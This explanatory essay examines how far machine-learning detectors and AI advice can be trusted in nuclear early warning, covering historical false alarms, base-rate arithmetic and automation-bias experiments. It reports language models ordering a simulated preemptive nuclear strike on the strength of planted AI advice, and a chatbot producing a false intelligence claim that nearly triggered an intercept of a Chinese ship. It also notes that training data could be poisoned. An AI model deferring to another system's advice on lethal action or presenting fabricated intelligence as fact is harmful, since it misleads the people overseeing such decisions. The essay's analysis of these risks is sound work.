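Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the computer at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet Union's Oko warning satellites, reported an ICBM launch from the United States, then four more. According to Chatham House, the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. The officer in command, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Hackaday's *The False Alarm That Nearly Sparked Nuclear War* (2021) quotes him as saying that 23 minutes passed before he realised that nothing had happened. High clouds had caused the alarm by reflecting sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors close to the autumn equinox.

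Of the four major alarms, this one is the best case for machine learning. A model trained on many such reflections might have rejected these, or at least lowered its confidence. However, Oko entered service only in late 1982, before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). September 1983 was therefore its first autumn equinox in service, and the available data might have contained few examples of sunlight at that angle, although earlier satellites could have supplied some. If engineers had known about the problem, they could also have written a rule to distrust detections when the sun, clouds and satellite lined up this way.

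### What Petrov knew and what others could have stopped

In the popular account, Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. The evidence for what he thought comes mainly from interviews he gave years later. In them, he said he had put the odds of a real attack at "50/50" when he made his judgement.

He knew a lot about the system's weaknesses. He was deputy head of the department that worked on its software and had spent weeks debugging the main computer. The Soviet Union had rushed the system into service, and twelve of its satellites had already failed. The warning's top reliability rating also made him suspicious, because he doubted the system could be that reliable in that night's conditions. But readings from other satellites matched the warning, and poor weather prevented a visual check. No radar had confirmed the missiles, but this was weak evidence of a false alarm so early in their supposed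 flight.

Petrov also guessed that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles and would come from more than one base. This reasoning happened to give the right answer in 1983, but it would have made the American displays of November 1979 more convincing, since they showed an attack on the expected scale. Engineers could easily program a minimum number of missiles into a warning system, but it might then dismiss a small real attack.

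Petrov's report also went to people who could have reached their own conclusions. He reported to the warning system's headquarters, which reported to the General Staff, which would have consulted the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Chatham House cites researchers who think the computer may have alerted the General Staff automatically. If so, Petrov could advise his superiors not to believe the alarm, but he could not keep it from them.

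A confirmed alarm would probably not have led straight to a launch. Chatham House writes that Soviet forces are believed to have planned to launch under attack rather than on warning alone. The alarm would more likely have led to a preliminary command, which would have readied the forces to receive a launch order. In a 2020 interview for Russia Matters' *This Week in History*, Podvig describes the standard procedure as waiting for nuclear explosions on Russian territory.

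Still, the chain of command might not have corrected a mistake. Earlier that month, Soviet air defence had confused a Korean airliner with an American reconnaissance plane and shot it down, killing 269 people. Soviet leaders also feared a surprise American attack. Petrov reduced the danger, but the evidence does not show that he alone prevented a nuclear war.

### A research rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. On Russian radar, it resembled an American Trident missile launched from a submarine. The computers classified it as a combat missile, according to Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat quoted by Russia Matters. Petrov's argument that a real attack would involve many missiles would have offered little reassurance here, because Russian planners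 had considered the possibility that the United States would explode one missile at high altitude to blind their radars before a larger attack.

The Oslo Nuclear Project, which has studied the Norwegian archives, confirms that Norway notified the Russian authorities before the launch, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crews. According to one Russian newspaper, the notice gave the launch site but no exact time, because the timing depended on the weather. Crews relaxed once they saw that the rocket was heading towards Spitsbergen, an Arctic island, and away from Russia. This took minutes by most accounts, though one Russian account puts the whole crisis at about half an hour.

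The main dispute is about how far up the chain of command the alarm went. President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had, for the first time, used the nuclear briefcase that connects the president with military leaders. A former CIA official later called this the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Podvig thinks it "highly unlikely" that the alarm reached Yeltsin and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. The Russian newspaper *Kommersant* suggested at the time that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of Russia's power during the war in Chechnya. Podvig rates the danger at three out of ten. His argument that a launch was not imminent is strong, because Russia did not plan to fire its missiles in response to a single incoming one. However, the public evidence does not establish when Yeltsin learned of the rocket.

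The radar had correctly detected a large rocket, so a more sensitive detector would not have helped. A learned classifier might have distinguished it from a Trident if the training data included similar research rockets. But this one had a greater boost range than earlier Norwegian rockets, and a classifier with no suitable examples might have labelled it a Trident with high confidence. Tracking the rocket for a few more minutes settled the question without machine learning, and passing Norway's letter to the radar crews could have settled it before the launch.

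## How far could a learned attack detector be trusted?

Whether to believe an alarm depends on how accurate the detector is and how often attacks happen (the base rate). No country has ever suffered a large nuclear missile attack, so the base rate is low and nobody knows its exact value. When attacks are this rare, even an excellent detector can raise more false alarms than true ones.

### What an alarm is worth

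Suppose, using invented numbers, that a real attack comes once in 100 years, and that a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. Over a century it would raise an average of 0.99 true alarms and 3.65 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real is 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 3.65), or about 21%. For someone deciding whether to believe an alarm, the false-alarm rate matters more here than the share of attacks caught. A tenfold lower false-alarm rate would raise the chance to about 73%, while catching every attack would raise it only from 21.3% to 21.5%.

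Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that is easier to reuse. The odds of an attack after an alarm equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely the alarm is during an attack than on an ordinary day. Here the odds beforehand are about 1 to 36,500 on a given day, and the alarm is 9,900 times more likely during an attack (0.99 ÷ 0.0001). The odds after the alarm are therefore 9,900 to 36,500, which is again a probability of 21%.

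False alarms have historically been more frequent than the invented rate. *The probability of accidental nuclear war* (Marsh, 1985) counts six at NORAD from 1978 to 1980. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses figures for 1977 to 1983, when officers held six threat assessment conferences, two in each of three years. That is an average of one every 14 months. For a detector that catches 99% of attacks, the table shows how likely an alarm is to be real at that rate and at the two invented rates.

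| How often attacks come | False alarm every 14 months | False alarm every 10,000 days | False alarm every 100,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 years | 0.1% | 3% | 21% |
| Once in 100 years | 1% | 21% | 73% |
| Once in 1,000 days (a crisis) | 30% | 91% | 99% |

The first column is too pessimistic, by an unknown amount, for a warning that reaches the president, because American officers are not known to have ever called a missile attack conference.

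### How a crisis changes the answer

In the bottom row, a crisis has raised the daily chance of attack to one in 1,000. With the same detector, giving a false alarm every 10,000 days, an alarm is now 91% likely to be real. This reasoning is sound if the danger really has risen that much, but leaders have to guess how much it has risen. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a Stanford study, calls such probabilities "fuzzy" because there may be so little evidence behind them. A leader who overestimates the danger in a crisis could believe an alarm is 91% likely to be real when the correct figure is 21%. False alarms may also become more frequent in a crisis, when both sides are moving forces and crews are looking harder for signs of attack.

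Warning procedures have taken tension into account for decades. In the *Appendix and Supplement* to their paper, Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's description of NORAD's formula, which in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence. Any two of these were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, intelligence could be one of the two, so a single faulty sensor could be enough to complete the assessment. Russian procedures also seem to relax in a crisis, when radar data alone can produce an attack signal, although the radars may then have to meet stricter criteria.

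Barrett and colleagues modelled how often a false alarm might lead the United States or Russia to launch. They assumed that leaders would need reports from both satellites and radar in calm periods, but from only one of them in a crisis. Their median estimate was just under 1% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%, which is too wide to be much use as a forecast. Crises accounted for about half of the average risk in the model, even though its assumptions imply an average of little more than half a day of crisis per year.

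A learned system could make it harder to tell how much of the confidence in a warning comes from tension rather than sensor data. In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a former Joint Staff official now at MIT, suggests that AI could quickly add intelligence about an adversary's nuclear readiness to the sensor data. The confidence score would then already reflect the crisis. A president who saw a score of 91% and adjusted it upward because of the tension would count the crisis twice. In the example above, this mistake would raise the apparent probability to 99.7%.

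### Learning without an example of an attack

Nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to construct artificial training data. Anand, Arias and colleagues (2021) point out in *Preemptive Discussions* that this data might not match the data the system receives in use. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* lists the shortage of training data among the technical barriers to trusting AI with nuclear decisions.

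Training data is much scarcer for some tasks than for others. A model that recognises the plume of a familiar missile can learn from real examples. For newer missiles, Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, expect engineers to add simulations based on the physics of rocket combustion. They note that there is little data on hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre in flight. A model that judges whether a whole set of tracks amounts to an attack would have to learn from simulations and exercises alone. These are based on what their designers expect an opponent to do, and Hruby and Miller warn that engineers could unknowingly build a misunderstanding of an adversary into the data.

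In ordinary object detection, models trained on synthetic images often do significantly worse on real ones, according to *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a review by Dutch and Swedish defence researchers (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026). The review finds that varying the synthetic images widely often helps more than making them look realistic. Adding even a few real images can also help a lot, possibly because they stop the model from relying on quirks of the simulation, but engineers don't have even a few real images of a mass attack. The review also suggests that the gap may be impossible to close completely, since some real-world variation is unpredictable.

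### Unfamiliar inputs

In the infrared tests described earlier, each model was trained and tested on images from the same collection. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection*, training models on two public collections and testing them on a third. The table compares an existing network, MSHNet, with a version they redesigned to work better on unfamiliar images.

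| Unfamiliar collection | Targets found, MSHNet | Targets found, redesigned | False pixels per million, MSHNet | False pixels per million, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUAA-SIRST | 95.4% | 97.2% | 15.3 | 2.3 |
| NUDT-SIRST | 78.4% | 82.5% | 38.4 | 32.3 |
| IRSTD-1K | 86.7% | 90.5% | 111.7 | 41.9 |

Both versions did well on NUAA-SIRST, so a change of collection does not always cause problems. The other two collections were harder. On IRSTD-1K, even the redesigned network had a false-pixel rate nearly eight times the 5.43 per million that Zhang and colleagues reported for a network trained on that collection. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different networks and image sizes.

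Older rule-based methods do not depend on training images, so a new collection affects them less, but they did not perform better. On IRSTD-1K they found between 62% and 82% of the targets, and most marked more false pixels than MSHNet did. Learned methods are also improving. *Understand Before Detect* (2026) describes a model that first learns from written descriptions of scenes and targets, and reports that it did best among the methods compared when tested on collections left out of training.

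Warning systems face bigger changes than these, including new satellites and enemy missiles with a different plume or flight path. Performance can also decline gradually as conditions move away from the training data, a problem engineers call model drift.

### Confidence scores and explanations

A confidence score can be badly wrong even if the model has learned its training data perfectly. Suppose engineers train a model on equal numbers of simulated attacks and ordinary days, and 99 of every 100 cases it scores at 99% are attacks. A 99% score then means the evidence is 99 times more likely during an attack than on an ordinary day. If attacks come once a century and the model judges one case a day, the odds of an attack after a 99% score are only 99 to about 36,500, or a probability of about 0.3%.

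Engineers can correct the detector's score with Bayes' rule only if they know the base rate of attacks. They also cannot check the corrected score against a long record of outcomes, as weather forecasters can with rain, because no early-warning system has data from a real nuclear attack. A percentage on a warning officer's screen would therefore look more precise than anyone could justify.

An explanation might help the crew judge a doubtful score, but a neural network does not provide one they can understand. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that this opacity could make a false alarm devastating. The crew could still look at the original sensor data, which is a safeguard if they have time. Hruby and Miller doubt that people could always notice an error or reach an independent result quickly enough.

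### Testing for very rare errors

A false alarm once in 10,000 days is too rare for ordinary testing to measure. If that were the true rate, the chance of seeing no false alarm in *n* days would be (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% after about 30,000 days, or 82 years. Engineers would need that long without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was lower than once in 10,000 days, and about 820 years for once in 100,000 days.

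Barrett and colleagues use a standard method for estimating the chance of an event that has never happened. They start by treating every probability as equally likely, then update on the cases in which the event did not happen. After *n* such cases, the average estimate is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). Ten years without a false alarm would give an estimate of about one in 3,650 days, still nearly three times the rate in the example. Barrett and colleagues apply the method to the chance that a leader would launch in response to a serious false alarm in calm times. They count one relevant case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which did not lead to a launch. The average estimate is therefore one in three, a figure that mainly reflects how little evidence one case provides.

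Engineers can run years of archived sensor data through a model in days, which should show how it handles familiar sunlight, debris and test launches. But the recordings come from old sensors and contain only the kinds of false alarm that have already happened. Simulations can add rare combinations of events, though Hofmeijer and colleagues caution that conclusions from simulated tests are only as good as the simulation.

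Hruby and Miller wrote in 2021 that methods for testing military AI were at a very early stage. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report, based on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, still describes the science of evaluating the most advanced AI as "nascent". It proposes tests designed for each nuclear use, covering false alarms, drift, manipulation, cybersecurity and how well people and software perform together.

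All these calculations assume that errors are accidental, but an adversary could cause them deliberately. Hruby and Miller write that tampering with training data is often hard to detect until the model makes a mistake. A state planning an attack might want to hide its missiles, while a third party might want to create a false alarm. Either could choose the timing, so an error rate measured in peacetime is a poor guide to this danger. A false alarm would do the most harm in a crisis, when leaders already have reason to expect an attack.

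### How fusion can weaken the second check

Dual phenomenology works well only if the two sensors fail independently. In the earlier example, each sensor erred once in 1,000 days, and both erred together only once in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's errors come from a shared cause that always makes both err. The sensors then err together about once in 10,000 days, roughly a hundred times as often as before, although each sensor's own error rate is unchanged. Even if only one error in a hundred had a shared cause, they would err together about once in 100,000 days, ten times as often as independent sensors.

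Sensor fusion can give two sensors' warnings a shared cause. Engineers may run both data streams through one program, or train the models for both sensors on the same flawed simulation. A fused model may also use one sensor to interpret the other. If a satellite has reported a launch, for example, the model might give a faint radar echo a higher score. This can be reasonable, but the crew should not then count the radar as independent confirmation. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* also distinguishes independent from correlated signals in its analysis of when an intelligence analyst should raise an alarm.

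Hruby and Miller describe a more ambitious kind of fusion, in which AI combines data from space and issues a warning before ground radar detects anything. They suggest that different types of space sensor could then provide the two independent checks. That would work only if the sensors failed for different reasons. The issue extends beyond the United States. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that China probably lacks dual phenomenology and is interested in fusion.

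Fusion can also catch attacks that a stricter rule would miss. If a system requires two sensors to detect an attack separately, and each independently detects 99% of attacks, the system will catch only about 98%. A fused model can catch some of the others because a strong signal from one sensor can make up for a weak signal from the other.

### The case for using it anyway

A learned detector should be compared with the existing system, which is far from perfect. Long, in the Federation of American Scientists' report, thinks the risk of a false alarm from AI is "likely modest" compared with the risk from today's partly automated assessment. He points out that computers already process most of the data and that models could learn from earlier missile launches. This is a good argument for using machine learning to identify single launches, but a weaker one for using it to judge a mass attack,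 because there are no earlier cases to learn from. Long also gives no error rates.

Fewer nuisance alarms would be valuable. From 1977 to 1983, American officers held between 43 and 255 conferences a year about possible threats, according to Barrett and colleagues. A learned detector that correctly explained most of these detections would leave crews more time for the rest. The extra time could matter most in a crisis, when crews might have too little to tell a false alarm from an attack. Sennott (1986) examined this fear with a mathematical model. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, lower false-alarm rates reduce the risk of war, but less than proportionally, partly because fewer past alarms provide less evidence that officers will dismiss the next one correctly.

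Machine learning might also help crews understand what they are seeing. Hruby and Miller suggest using it to compare a detection with earlier launches from the same place, distinguish nuclear missiles from conventional ones, and look for patterns that reveal a faulty sensor. Horowitz and colleagues think automated processing could help operators identify false cues. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites analysts who expect AI to reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, but adds that nearly all scholars see substantial risk in removing people from decisions about nuclear use. These are mostly forecasts, and no public test shows a learned system reducing both kinds of error in an operational nuclear warning centre.

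### What safeguards leave unsolved

One way to protect dual phenomenology is to give each sensor its own model and show the crew both results before any software combines them. Having different teams build the models from different data would remove some shared causes of error, but the teams might still rely on the same simulations or mistaken ideas about an opponent. Faults in the network or display that carries the models' results to the crew could also affect both. If crews insisted on two separate detections, they would be less able to catch faint attacks than if they used the combined data.

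Engineers could also let a model abstain when an input looks too different from its training data, leaving the crew to assess the data themselves. The model would have to detect that the input was unfamiliar, and it might have failed to do this with the Norwegian rocket of 1995. Because no model has been trained on a real mass attack, one that abstains readily might do so just when the crew most wanted its help.

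Crews might even take a model's abstention as a sign of attack. The appendix by Barrett and colleagues quotes Blair as writing that NORAD worried that saboteurs might cause unexplained sensor outages. NORAD considered the threat serious enough to justify treating an outage in a nuclear crisis as a positive indication of attack. Operators would need a clear rule that an abstention is not evidence for or against an attack, unless they have found a separate reason for concern.

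A more familiar precaution is to run the new model beside the old system, with live data but no power to raise an alarm. This works well for finding common faults. If a model made a certain error once in 100 days on average, a one-year trial would have about a 97% chance of revealing it, but less than a 4% chance of revealing an error that occurred once in 10,000 days. The trial would also almost certainly not include a real attack, so it would not show how the model responds to one.

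Keeping both systems permanently would preserve the old one as a check, but someone would have to decide what happens when they disagree. If either system alone could raise an alarm, and each independently gave a false alarm once in 10,000 days, a false alarm would occur about every 5,000 days. Requiring both to agree would make false alarms rarer but increase the chance of missing an attack.

The Federation of American Scientists' report also proposes "firebreaks", which would stop a support tool from moving into a more sensitive role without new tests, review and authorisation. A successful model would make such a rule harder to uphold. After it had correctly dismissed thousands of sunlit clouds and test launches, commanders might reasonably trust it to keep doing so, but they would still have no record of how it judged a large attack.

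## Do people trust machine warnings too much?

Having a person check a warning system's output is useful only if that person can tell when the machine is wrong. Automation bias, which means following a machine's advice despite other available evidence that it is wrong, might lead a warning crew to pass on a false alarm. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, or rejecting the machine's advice when it is right, which might lead a crew to dismiss a real attack.

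Automation bias can also occur when the machine gives no alert. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong alert, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because no alert appeared. If machine-learning software discarded a faint missile track as noise, a crew that no longer checked the raw data would make an error of omission.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish weak automation bias, in which people never look at the evidence against the machine, from strong automation bias, in which they look at it and follow the machine anyway. Better access to sensor data might correct weak bias but would do little for strong bias.

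Both automation bias and algorithm aversion have probably led to deaths in air defence. Jovchevski and colleagues cite the American Patriot missile batteries that shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003, killing three airmen. The operators followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, although they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the opposite error in 1988, when the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

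### Why a reliable machine is harder to check

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an officer reading the raw data and a machine are each right 90% of the time, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the officer has a good reason to investigate.

If engineers improve the machine until it is right 99% of the time, while the officer is still right 90% of the time, the machine will be right and the officer wrong in 9.9% of cases (0.99 × 0.10). The officer will be right and the machine wrong in 0.9% (0.01 × 0.90). The machine will therefore be right in about 92% of their disagreements. If it were right 99.9% of the time, that share would rise to about 99%.

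An officer who is right 90% of the time can cut their error rate from 10% to 1% by always deferring to a machine that is right 99% of the time. But the officer will then catch none of the machine's errors, whereas an independent reading would have contradicted nine-tenths of them. Deferring makes sense if all errors are about equally serious, but less sense if one could start a nuclear war or if the machine's good record comes from routine cases unlike the current one.

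Experience with a reliable machine also discourages checking. If the machine errs only once in a thousand cases, an officer who checks every case will find that almost every check seems like wasted effort. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

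People can also overreact to a machine's mistake. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in which people who had seen an algorithm err later rejected its advice, even though that advice was clearly better than human judgement. A crew could therefore trust a warning system too much until they first see it fail, and too little afterwards.

### Pilots and pathologists

People trusted automated advice too much even before machine learning. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Mosier and others in which professional pilots dealt with an engine fire in a simulator. When an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning, 75% did so, even though the cockpit instruments contradicted it. Only 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. Cockpits and training have changed a lot since then.

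In a recent study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples before seeing an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 cases they adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own assessment, which improved the answer 29 times and made it worse 38 times. Under time pressure, the experts did not follow bad advice more often, but their answers were further off when they followed it. This is worrying for missile warning, where crews have about three minutes to reach a first judgement.

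### A simulated nuclear crisis

The experiment closest to nuclear early warning comes from a 2024 undergraduate thesis, which its author, Tao, summarises in *AI-nuclear integration*. The 113 participants judged five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first.

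One group worked without AI. The other two also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, though Tao controlled its contents. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One AI-assisted group received reliable assessments every time, while the other received an unreasonably high risk estimate for one of the safer crises.

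In the fifth crisis, which was the test, the indicators did not look especially dangerous, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a preemptive strike. Of the participants whose AI had always been reliable, 31.4% ordered the strike, compared with 8.8% of those without AI and 9.1% of those who had seen the AI fail. People with the reliable AI also gave higher estimates of the risk, so the advice seems to have changed their beliefs as well as their decisions.

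The effect is large, but the experiment had only 113 participants, and the percentages correspond to 11 of 35 people, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44. If people with the reliable AI had ordered strikes at the same rate as those without AI, about three would have done so instead of 11. A rough 95% range for the difference between those two groups is 5 to 41 percentage points. The experiment is decent evidence that the advice increased the number of strikes, but it gives only a rough estimate of the size of the increase.

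Tao lists other limits. About 68% of participants reported no significant relevant expertise, and answering a survey is very different from working in a warning centre. The survey tested the effect in only one crisis, which might not be typical. The task also differed from missile warning in an important way, because participants were predicting a launch from political and military signs, while a warning crew has to decide whether a detected missile is real.

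The study also had no group advised by a human. People might have followed a confident military analyst just as readily, which would make the problem trust in advice generally. Other studies disagree about whether the source of advice matters. In the West Point experiment described below, people changed their answers almost as often after advice from a human as after advice from an AI. But Jovchevski and colleagues describe a trust game in which some players had already judged that their partner was very unlikely to cooperate. Without advice, 6% of these players cooperated, compared with 44% of those who were given advice to cooperate that was labelled as AI-generated. Advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

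Real officers might be more careful than Tao's participants because the stakes are much higher, and senior leaders may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But both would be under more stress and might face thousands of indicators instead of 25. They could also have years of good experience with a system, while the participants had only four crises' worth. This difference is especially worrying because a longer run of correct answers gives people more reason to stop checking.

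Tao also gave the task to two language models, running each one ten times with the reliable AI's advice and ten times without it. In the final crisis, neither model ordered a strike without the advice, but with it GPT-3.5 ordered one in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Both models are now obsolete, and ten runs is a small sample. Still, the result supports Tao's recommendation that a second AI system should give its own assessment before seeing the first one's output, since it might otherwise repeat the first one's mistake.

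### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran a larger experiment, testing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. The civilians were all aged 25 or under and had some university education.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten timed rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each. They first gave their own answer. In most rounds, they then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing.

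The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. They cover only the rounds with AI advice.

| Measure | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Received right advice but did not switch, as a share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

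The second row is the most useful for judging automation bias because it leaves out the rounds in which the advice was right and adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did.

The numbers do not support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that algorithm aversion, their name for the third row, was much more common than automation bias in both groups. The totals, 1,592 rounds for civilians and 516 for cadets, are about what one would expect if they included every easy round with AI advice. The third row therefore seems to include people who rejected nothing, because their first answer already matched the advice and they had no reason to switch. The paper acknowledges that its measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer, but counting people who already agreed with the AI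 would be a bigger problem.

The similar figures may hide a difference between the groups. Cadets answered 77% of the practice rounds correctly and civilians 52%, which is close to guessing. If cadets also started with the right answer more often in the main test, fewer of them received correct advice that contradicted their answer. The study provides good evidence about automation bias but little about algorithm aversion.

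The paper also reports how often people changed their answers, whether or not the advice was right. Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. For civilians the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. (An earlier table in the paper gives overall switching rates about twice as high, so the comparison is more informative than the levels.) Cadets seem to have considered how much testing the adviser had undergone, as a commander would want. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group.

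Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI are likely reasons the cadets did better. Cadets scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI. They were enthusiastic about its benefits but more worried about its dangers, and less likely to believe it was more accurate than people. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and they expect to use such tools in combat.

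However, nobody in the experiment was assigned to receive training, so the results cannot show that training caused the difference. Cadets had already chosen a military career and passed a selective admissions process. They also took the test three years later than the civilians, after chatbots had made AI much more familiar. In the statistical model, neither a person's AI background nor their practice score predicted who would follow wrong advice. Something about the cadets probably protected them, but it might have been discipline, confidence or motivation as much as knowledge of AI.

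Even the cadets followed the advice in about one in twelve of the rounds where it was wrong, and the study did not test errors of omission. The cadets were students identifying pictures of aircraft, so experienced warning officers might do better or worse. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in which wrong AI advice misled radiologists at every level of experience, and a 1998 study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

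### When the advice suits the group

Participants in these two experiments decided alone, while nuclear decisions usually involve groups and a hierarchy. Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, describe a workshop run by the European Leadership Network, a group of past, present and future European leaders. The workshop's participants included military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. They worked in groups through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times, first with ordinary intelligence and diplomacy, then with AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption, and finally with added warnings about points where bias might affect their decisions.

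Participants treated the AI's output as confirmation when it matched what their group expected, and were more likely to set it aside than explore it when it did not. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one said. Clear graphs and confidence intervals made the output seem more credible, even when nobody understood how the system had produced it. Participants also worried that leaders might be tempted to take more risks if the AI predicted a low chance of war.

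These are participants' reflections, and Pogrebna and Paul do not report how often people followed good or bad advice. Every group also went through the three versions in sequence, so any improvement in the last one could have come from practice. The workshop still suggests that automation bias and algorithm aversion can occur in the same people. Leaders might accept a false alarm too easily if they expected an attack, or dismiss a real one if they thought war was impossible.

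### A false report about a Chinese ship

A recent American incident shows how a machine's mistake can get past many people. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, with armed personnel getting ready to board and military aircraft already in the air.

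*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises how the error arose. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report. The report therefore looked like ordinary intelligence work, and readers had little sign that a chatbot had supplied its central claim.

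Shortly before the planned boarding, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and stopped the operation. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since a boarding would not necessarily have led to fighting, but it would have been a serious confrontation between two nuclear-armed states.

The account depends on four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior senators have asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate. It notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish the failures.

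The incident involved intelligence analysis, not a missile-warning system. The main lesson for warning crews is that the officials caught the error because they could check the original intelligence and, since a ship moves slowly, had time to do so. A warning crew might have neither the original data nor the time to check it.

### What a human in the loop can add

Militaries often say a system has a "human in the loop" when a person must approve its output before anything happens. Official pledges of human control over nuclear weapons rely on a similar idea. But this approval adds little protection if the person sees only the machine's summary.

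Suppose a machine produces ten false alarms, and an officer with separate sensor data would recognise nine of them as false. An officer with only the machine's summary can reject only the alarms that look strange, perhaps one or two. A person reviews the alarms in both cases, but the second officer has almost no independent information to check them against. American officers had such information in 1980 because they could compare their displays with the sensors. Petrov had it too, because he knew the Soviet system's weaknesses.

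People may also read AI summaries less critically over time. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school, published that January, in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A chatbot's fluent text may encourage this more than a detector's score would, so the finding applies best to AI that briefs leaders or writes intelligence reports.

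Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a person who rubber-stamps a machine's advice can be morally worse than no person at all. The person is there to judge the particular case, and the machine's usual reliability does not justify a decision when the evidence in front of them points the other way. This argument is persuasive when the person has time to examine that evidence. When they don't, the evidence is not really accessible, so Jovchevski and colleagues would not call the mistake automation bias, and the fault lies with whoever designed the job.

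Institutions can also encourage people to defer to a machine they do not trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted the reliability of software that predicts reoffending but preferred to use it because it reduced their professional risk. A warning officer might reason the same way, since an officer who follows the machine can blame it for a mistake but one who wrongly overrides it has to defend a personal judgement.

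The president will probably see only a summary, because the one-minute briefing in Blair's timeline leaves no time to study sensor data. The warning crews are therefore the people best placed to catch a machine's mistake, and their doubts need to reach the president along with the machine's assessment. A briefing that gave only a combined confidence score could hide an experienced officer's disagreement.

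### Which remedies have evidence

Tao's experiment provides the most direct evidence that training could reduce overtrust. In it, people who had seen the AI fail ordered strikes about as often as people without AI. The training needed only one example, but the experiment tested people minutes later, so it is unclear how long the effect would last for an officer who then saw the system work correctly for years.

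The experiment also could not show whether people had become better judges of the AI or had just stopped trusting it. In the final crisis the AI's advice contradicted the other evidence, so people could reach the better answer by ignoring the advice. An AI that had failed in one of four crises also deserved less trust. A better test would include both false warnings and real ones that are hard to see in the raw data. Good training should reduce the number of false warnings people accept without increasing the number of real ones they reject.

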